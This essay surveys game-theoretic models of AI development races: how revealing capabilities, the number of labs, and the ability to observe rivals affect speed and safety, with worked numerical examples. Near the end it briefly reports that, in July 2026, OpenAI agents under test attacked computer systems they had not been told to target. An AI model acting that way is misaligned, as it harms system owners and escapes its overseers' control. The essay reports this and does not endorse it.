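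The space race illustrates how openness between close rivals can do harm. The American government knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, he made the American programme more urgent, and the United States launched a satellite within four months.

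These cases make the two effects easier to understand but do not test the model, since the researchers chose them to illustrate it. They are also mainly about speed and the number of weapons, and give little evidence of whether either side took fewer precautions. South Africa's secret nuclear programme, another example, fits less well. The researchers class it as a race with a small gap, but South Africa was far weaker than the superpowers.

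The history of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much better idea of what a bomb required and how long it would take to build. The United States greatly increased its spending, and later carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

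AI development may follow the same path. Leads have been short since 2024, so a small advantage does not seem to have decided much so far. If AI-driven research makes leads grow instead, telling rivals about one's capabilities would become more dangerous as developers approached AGI.

Developers' beliefs about decisiveness also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat *m* as a fixed number that both sides know, but they point out that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. They also warn that exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress can needlessly increase the risk. A company that announces it is close to AGI may therefore alarm its rivals both by revealing its strength and by persuading them that a small lead will settle the race.

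### Losers who can also cause a disaster

In the 2013 model, a losing team cannot cause harm. Real competitors, however, test and use dangerous systems before anyone has won, so a company in third place can still have a serious accident.

Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of both sides' precautions:

overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

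If γ is 1, only the winner's safety matters, as before, and if it is 0.5, both states' safety counts equally. Risk rises as γ falls, whatever the states know about each other, because each state's precautions still reduce its chance of winning by as much but now control only part of the danger. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and both already take less than full precautions, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts safety by 45 per cent at an enmity of 0.9.

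The change also affects which states take the most risks. Weak states become somewhat more careful when enmity is below its maximum, because their choices now matter even if they lose. Fairly capable states become the most dangerous, and they are also more likely to win.

### Two rivals and many

The 2023 result comes from a model of two developers, so it doesn't establish what happens when many race. With two developers, disclosure reveals a single gap, wide or narrow. With five, it may reveal that the first two are almost level and the other three are far behind, which would give the leaders a reason to hurry and the followers a reason to slow down. AI development looked much like this at the end of 2026.

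The net effect of these reactions depends on who can cause harm. Greater caution among followers achieves little if only the winner's safety matters, because they were unlikely to win, but it may achieve a great deal if any developer can cause a disaster. The two-state model is not enough to determine the net effect. The 2013 model does allow many teams, but it leaves out luck and the harm that losing teams can cause.

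Followers may not slow down if they strongly fear the leader's victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyzes races between states and finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Revealing a large lead could therefore lower the risk when the rival is a commercial competitor but raise it when the rival is a military one.

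*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which two states each choose to pause work on superintelligence or race, and racing is assumed to carry a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Here too the danger is greatest when the two are nearly level, since racing is then most tempting. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to catch up, so a wide gap does not make both sides careful. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause rational in more cases, much as low decisiveness does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues' paper has not been peer reviewed.

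In their Effective Altruism Forum summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution readers against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### An experiment on falling behind

People may not behave as these equilibria predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online, asked each to act as a company in a technology race, and analysed the choices of 338 people.

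In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in the round:

| Choice | If the rival chooses Safe | If the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Losers always kept their earnings from the rounds.

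In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but only 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. Mutual caution was much better in the two riskier groups, but it was fragile, because if one of two careful players chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize and, even in the riskiest group, face only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

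Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in each of the other groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would help explain their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

The clearest other pattern was that players imitated their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later, though this link was weaker.

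The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less careful, is not strong. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead no longer made that player more careful. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*), partly because choosing Unsafe was the way to get ahead.

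The experiment cannot show whether AGI developers should reveal how strong they are. All the players could see both sides' progress, choices and accumulated risk, so there was no comparison group in which this information was private. Each race had only two players, and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and the public. The players were also individuals competing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, without the boards, investors and safety staff that influence a company's decisions.

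Still, the imitation suggests that a rival's visible behaviour may matter as much as its strength. If companies imitate each other as the players did, news that one has dropped a safety test could lead others to drop theirs, and visible caution could spread in the same way. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because earlier events in a race affected both players' choices and the researchers did not vary the opponent's behaviour themselves.

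Pham and colleagues extended the same game to races of three to five players, but used AI models instead of people. Adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. Some models became less careful when they fell behind, though their instructions could reverse this. When tested on its understanding of the game, one small model recalled the rules almost perfectly but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. These simulations are therefore weak evidence about how people would behave in a larger race, and even weaker evidence about how companies would.

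## How the number of developers affects speed and caution

A new developer can make a race more dangerous even if developers learn nothing about each other's strength. In the 2013 model, for instance, extra teams usually increase the risk. Publishing a method or a set of weights can therefore increase the risk by bringing in developers who couldn't compete before.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

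*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its part of the pool between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the arrival of AGI.

When the same pool of resources is divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger proportion of its share into speed, because a firm with rivals can lose the race to AGI by spending heavily on safety. As a made-up example, suppose a single firm with 100 units of resources would put 40 into speed and 60 into safety, while five firms with 20 units each would each put 14 into speed and 6 into safety. With five firms, total spending on speed rises from 40 to 70 units, and unless the firms share their findings, only 6 units of safety work protect the first AGI.

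Because the total pool of resources is fixed, the model describes the break-up of a large company better than the arrival of a new one with its own money. It also assumes that being first to develop AGI is enormously valuable. If several firms could earn almost as much by developing it at the same time, they would have less reason to move resources from safety to speed.

Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then pursue both speed and safety. With many competitors, they make a catastrophe more likely.

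An additional developer can also reduce the risk if it is unusually careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government-backed project putting safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private firms to be more cautious.

### Racing at a negative expected value

The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI. In larger markets, every firm expects to lose but races anyway.

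A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, a catastrophe costs every firm 40, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40 per cent. If *n* firms are equally likely to win, each one's expected value from the race is:

0.6 × 100/n − 0.4 × 40

| Number of firms | Expected value to each firm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 |
| 5 | −4 |

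The critical size here lies between three and four firms. With five firms, all would be better off if nobody built AGI, since each would get 0 instead of −4. But a firm that drops out alone still faces the danger from the other four. If the chance of a catastrophe stays at 40 per cent, that firm's expected value is −16. Dropping out would leave the firm better off only if it reduced that chance to below 10 per cent.

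The example keeps the chance of a catastrophe constant to isolate the effect of dividing the prize. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that chance rises with the number of firms, which lowers the expected value further.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the size of the catastrophe does not deter firms at all. The loss appears in every firm's payoff, so it cancels out of each firm's decision about when to deploy. In the example above, racing is worth 12 more than dropping out, and it would be even if the loss from a catastrophe were 400 instead of 40.

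The cancellation holds only if one firm's choice doesn't change the risk. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 400 and one firm's departure would cut its chance from 40 to 36 per cent, that firm does better by leaving. A larger catastrophe can therefore discourage a firm from staying if its own work adds noticeably to the danger. In a crowded field, each firm may reasonably think its own contribution is small.

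Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think their result helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while investing billions in AGI. A company like theirs could sincerely want a rule that slows everyone, because the rule would protect it from both its rivals and a catastrophe. But the behaviour has other possible explanations. An executive may believe that the company is more careful than its rivals and that the world is safer if it wins, or may want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

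### The price of a month's delay

Gan's model keeps each lab's computing power the same when the number of labs changes. It covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout this period, while the share for safety stays fixed. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

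Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if one has not happened yet. Hazard accumulates over time, so a hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means about an 11 per cent probability of catastrophe in that year.

With Gan's main figures, the safety knowledge gained by going slower outweighs the longer exposure to existing models, so delay reduces the danger. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if:

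V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols mean:

- V is the reduction in total hazard if every lab takes one month longer.
- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the value a lab loses by receiving its payoff a month later.
- κ measures how much an early arrival helps a lab win commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e to the power κ.
- π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value. The rest is value that the labs keep whoever wins.

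Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5 for three labs. With this κ, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

For one of the three labs, a month's delay costs 0.25 per cent in waiting and 2.5 per cent in lost chances of winning, or 2.75 per cent altogether. But a lab that slows down alone removes only its own third of the hazard. So V/3 must be at least 2.75 per cent, and V must be at least three times that, about 8.3 per cent a month. This minimum has three parts:

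- 0.25 per cent for waiting
- 0.50 per cent because each lab ignores the two-thirds of the benefit that comes from its rivals' delay
- 7.5 per cent for the contest with the other two labs

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, delay doesn't change who wins, and the labs together take the whole reduction in hazard into account. They would accept a month's delay to reduce hazard by 0.25 per cent. A month's delay that reduced it by 5 per cent would therefore be well worth it for the industry, but no lab would delay alone for that reduction.

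### From two labs to five

Adding a lab raises the required reduction because each lab takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard and can increase its own chance of winning at the expense of one more rival. The prize also becomes a smaller share of the industry's value, but this decrease is too small to offset the extra competition.

The table shows the results when the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. The minimum for five labs is calculated from Gan's formula.

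| Labs | Minimum reduction in hazard per month of delay | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five racing | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

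The risk is the same with four labs as with five only because the labs have reached the limit of what they can put into capability research. Safety uses 5 per cent of their computing, so capability research can use at most 95 per cent. At that limit they have no computing left to serve customers, which real companies could hardly afford.

These probabilities illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 per cent for three labs from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chooses κ so that three racing labs spend 50 per cent of their computing on capability research. The model produces the 53 and 81 per cent when only the number of labs changes.

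Gan also tries a starting risk of 25 per cent. Three labs then require a 1.7 per cent reduction in hazard to accept a month's delay, still almost seven times the minimum under a common rule. His method doesn't work for starting risks below about 12 per cent, because no value of κ makes three labs choose the 50 per cent research share. He notes that median risks in surveys of AI researchers have been 5 to 10 per cent. Those researchers were not asked specifically about a full-speed takeoff, so their estimates are not directly comparable, but they show how much the results depend on the chosen starting risk.

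In this range, the decisiveness of the contest matters about as much as the number of labs. If κ is halved, three racing labs have a 49 per cent risk of catastrophe, slightly less than two labs with the original κ. Arriving first would bring a smaller reward if customers could easily switch to a better model later, so three companies in such a market might be safer than two in a market where the first keeps its customers.

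The number of labs also affects how rivals respond when one holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should slow down if one firm makes a credible commitment to do so. In Gan's model with N labs, rivals slow down when one lab holds back slightly only if the prize, divided by the value each lab keeps anyway, exceeds N(N − 2). With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the ratio must be above 3, and with five, above 15. If the ratio is lower, the rivals speed up, because their better chance of winning makes each month of lead more valuable to them.

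With three labs and Gan's main figures, rivals don't respond if one lab cuts its research slightly, but they do if it makes a large cut. If one lab cuts its research to the 0.06 per cent that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, still far above the 6 per cent under the common rule.

### If each lab brings its own danger

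Gan's main version assumes that the total hazard does not depend on the number of labs as long as they all work at the same speed. With five labs, for example, each carries a fifth of it. This isolates the effect of competition, but it also assumes that an extra lab adds to the hazard only if it makes the others hurry.

Gan therefore also considers a version in which every lab brings a fixed hazard of its own, equal to what one of three labs carries in the main version. Putting his figures into the revised formula gives these minimum reductions in hazard for a month of delay:

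| Racing labs | Total hazard stays fixed | Each lab adds its own hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

When each lab adds its own hazard, the incentive to race is strongest with three labs. A fourth lab makes each one slightly more willing to wait, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize and so gains less from a month's lead, but still bears the consequences of its own hazard.

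Each of five labs is then exactly as careful as each of two would be. If all five work at the speed that two labs would choose, their total hazard is two and a half times as high. Gan finds that total risk rises with each lab added, from one to five, but he checked this only for his chosen figures, so it may not hold in general.

Whether a new lab adds to the total hazard depends on how it comes about. If a company splits in two and each half trains half as many systems, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the total hazard stays the same. If an outsider builds another frontier system, it probably adds danger. A company that trails by a year may add less, because it repeats steps that others have already survived, but its safeguards may be weaker than theirs were.

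Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals and assumes that all labs are equally advanced and have the same amount of computing power. Its results are therefore more informative about a fourth company joining OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the frontier than about a tenth company joining the labs behind them.

### Careless teams among careful ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *To regulate or not* using a different model. The teams in their model tend to copy whichever strategy earns more instead of calculating an equilibrium, so successful strategies spread.

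A careless team works *s* times as fast as a careful one but may suffer a setback that costs it everything. The probability of a setback is *p* if it never takes precautions. In a short race, where the final prize outweighs all earnings on the way, the teams do better collectively by being careful when:

p > 1 − 1/s

If all the teams are careless, the prize arrives *s* times as fast, but each team keeps its share with a probability of only 1 − *p*. Carelessness is therefore worse for the teams as a group if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, regardless of how many teams there are.

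Careful work spreads more easily than careless work only above a higher threshold:

p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

A careful team can win only if every team in its group is careful, and it then gets 1/N of the prize. A careless team can win in any group, getting the whole prize if it is the only careless one, half if there are two, and so on. These shares add up to H.

If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are:

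| Teams | Careful work is better for the group if the setback risk is above | Careful work spreads more easily if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

Between the two thresholds, the teams would be better off if they were all careful, but carelessness tends to win. This range widens with each additional team, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless team, which then wins. In a short race, making careful teams share the losses from a setback does not change either threshold, because a careful team that faces a careless one would not have won anything anyway.

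Careful work is more common in a long race, where the teams live mainly on what they earn along the way. As more teams join, each still pays its own safety costs but gets a smaller share of the market. Han and colleagues find that adding teams widens the range of cases in which the teams would earn more by taking risks. But their measure of welfare covers only the teams' own earnings, so it does not justify risks that could kill people outside the industry.

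The three models predict, for different reasons, that more developers increase the danger in a short race. All three assume a valuable prize for finishing first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if their assumptions were unrelated.

### Independent chances of a fatal mistake

There is also a simple argument that does not depend on competition. Each developer may make a fatal mistake, so more developers means more chances for someone to make one. If each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and their mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one is:

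1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one does is about 14 per cent for three developers and 40 per cent for ten. The same effect appears in Gan's version with a separate hazard for each lab. Five developers would each have to reduce their risk to about 3 per cent to be no more dangerous than three at 5 per cent.

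The formula assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. That may be true of an AI system that escapes and cannot be stopped, but perhaps not of one that other developers' systems could help contain. The formula also counts companies, although the danger comes from the systems they build. One company that trains ten different systems in a hurry may take more chances than three companies that train one each. A merger therefore reduces the risk only if the merged company takes fewer chances than the separate companies would have.

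### Shared methods and shared mistakes

Developers' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and often train models in similar ways. A developer that distills a stronger model may copy its faults along with its abilities. If all developers rely on the same safety method, it protects them all if it is sound, but they may all fail for the same reason if it is faulty.

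Suppose that with probability *c* the developers' results coincide completely, so that all succeed or all fail, and that otherwise they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe becomes:

cp + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The table gives the result when each developer has a 5 per cent chance of a fatal mistake.

| Developers | Fully independent (c = 0) | Partly shared (c = 0.5) | Fully shared (c = 1) |
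|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% | 5% |

Shared methods therefore weaken the argument that more developers mean more risk. If the developers always succeed or fail together, extra developers add nothing to the risk. Shared methods still have a drawback, because when all developers fail together, none of them has a sound system that could help deal with the failure. The table also holds each developer's risk at 5 per cent, but similar methods may change how much risk developers are willing to take.

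Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release an AI system early or test it first. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. They find that the more alike the two technologies are, the more likely the firms are to release too early.

A head start is most useful against a rival whose system also turns out to be safe, because a rival with an unsafe system would have to withdraw it anyway. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the two are independent, both are safe 64 per cent of the time. If the systems are always either both safe or both unsafe, both are safe 80 per cent of the time. Early release is more tempting in the second case, even though each system is still only 80 per cent likely to be safe.

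Similarity between systems can also make firms delay release. If two systems are almost the same, a firm can learn whether its own is safe by watching what happens when its rival releases first. Choi and colleagues find that this can lead to too few early releases when testing before release is unreliable. But in their model, firms can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm. If the rival's release caused an irreversible loss of control, a firm that had waited could not use what it learned.

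## Knowing whether rivals have slowed down

Test scores show how capable a rival's released model is, but not whether the rival is still training a stronger one. In the races modeled in 2013 and 2023, developers cannot respond to a rival that holds back. If developers can watch one another and adjust, the others may stop when one does.

*Racing to Ruin* quotes two heads of AI companies who discussed a possible pause at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

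### When each firm sees the other stop

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, shows that two firms may stop advancing their technology without any agreement. In the model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it disappears once both have stopped.

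Advancing a little further raises a firm's future profits by some percentage, but risks losing all of them. The firm should stop when the hazard is at least as large as the percentage gain. That gain depends on how far the rival has got, which gives two thresholds:

- The lower threshold is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm a monopolist.
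- The upper threshold is where a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and had just stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the frontier always ends up between these thresholds.

The upper limit follows from reasoning backwards. Suppose both firms have reached the upper threshold and firm A stops. Firm B is then advancing alone, and the extra profit no longer justifies the risk, so B stops as well. A can therefore foresee that stopping will end the danger. If A continued instead, its best outcome would be for B to stay where it was, and even then the extra profit would be too small to justify the risk. So A stops, and B can reason in the same way.

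The lower limit depends on the assumption that a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage gain a firm gets from its own progress. Under that assumption, the last firm still advancing has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist.

In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh extend the upper limit, but not the lower one, to any number of firms. If three firms have reached the threshold, the first to stop knows that the other two will see it stop. Each of those two knows that if it also stops, the last firm will prefer to stop too.

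The threshold itself can rise as firms are added. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's share of the market depends on how advanced it is compared with its rivals. With one set of the paper's figures, *n* level firms continue as long as:

0.3 + (1 − 1/n) > 0.2 × exp(0.4t)

The 0.3 is what a firm gains by making its own product more valuable, and 1 − 1/*n* is what it gains by taking customers from rivals. The right-hand side is the hazard after the firms have advanced for time *t*. The paper works this out for two firms, and the other rows apply the same formula.

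| Firms | Latest time at which they stop | Probability of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 85% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 89% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 92% |

Most of the increase comes from the second firm. The figures are illustrative, but they show that two firms that can observe each other perfectly may still stop very late. Even at the lower threshold, 1.9, the probability of disaster is 44 per cent, twice the probability for a firm with no rival.

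### When news travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that there is a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the average delay is too long, both firms racing until disaster is an equilibrium, although stopping may be one too.

If firms learn quickly enough that a rival has stopped, they all eventually stop in every equilibrium, provided that the hazard has an upper limit and a racing rival continues to hurt profits. But each firm would rather stop second, because it gains a little ground after its rival stops. The firms may therefore go past the upper threshold while each waits for the other, though not far if delays are short.

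In a numerical example that takes the model's unit of time to be a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 25 per cent. Racing carries a hazard rate of 1 a year, or a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profits to each firm, while racing until disaster is worth only 1.2 years' worth. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if news of a rival's slowdown takes at least 15 years on average to arrive. When racing is this deadly, slow news alone is unlikely to stop firms from holding back.

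### When a rival may never stop

Doubt about the rival can do much more damage, for example when each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call this type of rival "crazy", but it could also represent a developer that does not believe in the danger.

Faster detection has two opposite effects. If both firms are expected to stop on a certain date, each is more tempted to continue until it sees the other stop, because waiting for confirmation has less of a downside, but if both wait, neither stops. Faster detection also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will notice sooner and follow.

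The table gives payoffs in years of current profit, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* and the figures above. Each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational.

| Average delay in noticing a stop | Stop on the expected date | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Race until disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
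| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 40 months, keeping to the date is better than waiting for confirmation, so rational firms can stop together in equilibrium. Racing is also an equilibrium, because stopping first is worse than racing. At 12 months, stopping first is still worse than racing, and each firm would rather wait for confirmation than keep to the date, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. At three months, stopping first is better than racing. Restraint becomes possible again, but the paper's formula still allows up to a 56 per cent chance that two rational firms race until disaster.

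In this example, faster detection makes the firms stop holding back only when distrust is extreme. If each firm thought its rival had more than about a 12 per cent chance of being rational, there would be no dangerous middle range. If each put that chance below about 5 per cent, they would race however quickly news travelled. Firms can hold back even when trust is this low because a successful joint stop is worth so much more than a race.

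Some of these results depend on the hazard disappearing when development stops. If existing systems remained dangerous, a firm would gain less from stopping because it would still face that danger. The upper threshold also depends on firms stopping permanently. If they can restart, the threat of a new race might lead them to stop earlier, but similar threats could also prolong a race.

### Choosing a pace

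In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, so the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up.

The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a leader that is not too far ahead waits for its rival, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. Whether each pattern is an equilibrium depends on how the hazard of running ahead of safety compares with two limits:

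- lower limit = (1 − g)(α − β)
- upper limit = (1 − g)α

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

Below the lower limit, only racing is an equilibrium out of racing and lasting restraint. Between the limits, both are. Above the upper limit, only lasting restraint is, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster safety research lowers both limits and so favours restraint.

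Between the limits, the threat of a race can keep both firms restrained. Each firm keeps to the pace as long as the other does, and races forever if the other exceeds it. This works only if each firm finds out about a breach in time.

Suppose a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a time *L*, until it deploys them. The firm could then go at full speed in secret and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacted. The table applies the paper's formula with *g* = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, where the limits are 0.5 and 1. The time units don't correspond to real durations, so only the comparison between rows matters.

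| Hazard when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which restraint can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Firms can continue to hold back despite more secrecy when the danger is greater, because a secret lead is worth less if a disaster is likely to end it. If they think the danger is moderate, they need to see much more of each other's work to keep holding back.

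### What internal models hide

Developers have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and let it interview staff. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to three times the earlier rate.

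Outsiders could have missed this change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models rule out that interpretation. This evidence is about one company, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic removed a great deal from the published report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

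The gap may matter more than it does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where hidden models earn nothing and harm nobody until a firm deploys them. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, so a hidden model can extend a secret lead. A hidden model can also do damage before its release, as in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents under test attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to target.

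### More than two developers

Fudenberg and Koh's results are for two firms, except for the upper threshold with perfect visibility. Simple arithmetic suggests how extra rivals might affect detection and trust, but it is not a proof.

Suppose that a developer notices each rival's stop after six months on average, and that each rival has a 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop. If the delays and the rivals' attitudes are independent, the results are:

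| Rivals | Average time until all their stops are confirmed | Probability that all are willing to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 90% |
| 2 | 9 months | 81% |
| 4 | 12.5 months | 66% |
| 9 | 17 months | 39% |

A single inspector with access to every company could remove much of the extra delay, but it could not make an unwilling developer stop.

Punishing cheating also becomes harder with more developers. If one of two developers exceeds the agreed pace, the other can respond by racing, which hurts the cheater. If one of five does, any developer that races in response also hurts the three others that kept to the pace. Each may therefore prefer to overlook a small breach or hope that another responds, and a developer that expects this has less to fear from cheating.

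Not every developer needs watching, however. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on the leader's technology. A company a year behind could continue at full speed without adding to the danger until it neared the frontier. At the end of 2026, restraint by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might therefore have been enough for a time. But if the leaders slow down, followers can catch up, and more companies then have to hold back.

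This argument fails if followers' systems are dangerous in their own right. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that, in that case, a company that stopped might encourage the others to race for longer, because stopping would reduce the danger for those that continued.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Before there were formal models of restraint under observation, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out what would help AI companies cooperate on safety. All three worked at OpenAI. They identified five conditions:

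- *High trust.* Each company thinks the others are likely to cooperate.
- *Shared upside.* Cooperation by everyone is worth a lot.
- *Low exposure.* A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- *Low advantage.* A company gains little by exploiting others' cooperation.
- *Shared downside.* Everyone does badly if nobody cooperates.

In the first section's example of two developers, where the loser gets 50, a developer gets 67.5 if both are careful and 30 if only it is. If it hurries, it gets 60 against a careful rival and 45 against a hurried one. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, being careful pays when:

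67.5p + 30(1 − p) > 60p + 45(1 − p)

This requires *p* to be above two-thirds. If a careful developer were less exposed to a hurried rival, getting 40 instead of 30, *p* would only need to be above 40 per cent.

Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation is harder when the leading companies are closely matched, because each gains more by exploiting the others' restraint. They also expect companies to build trust by being open about their intentions and actions. But *Racing to Ruin* argues that a company that can check its rival quickly may wait instead of stopping first. Askell and colleagues add that when companies can invest more or less in safety, the line between cooperating and defecting may be unclear.

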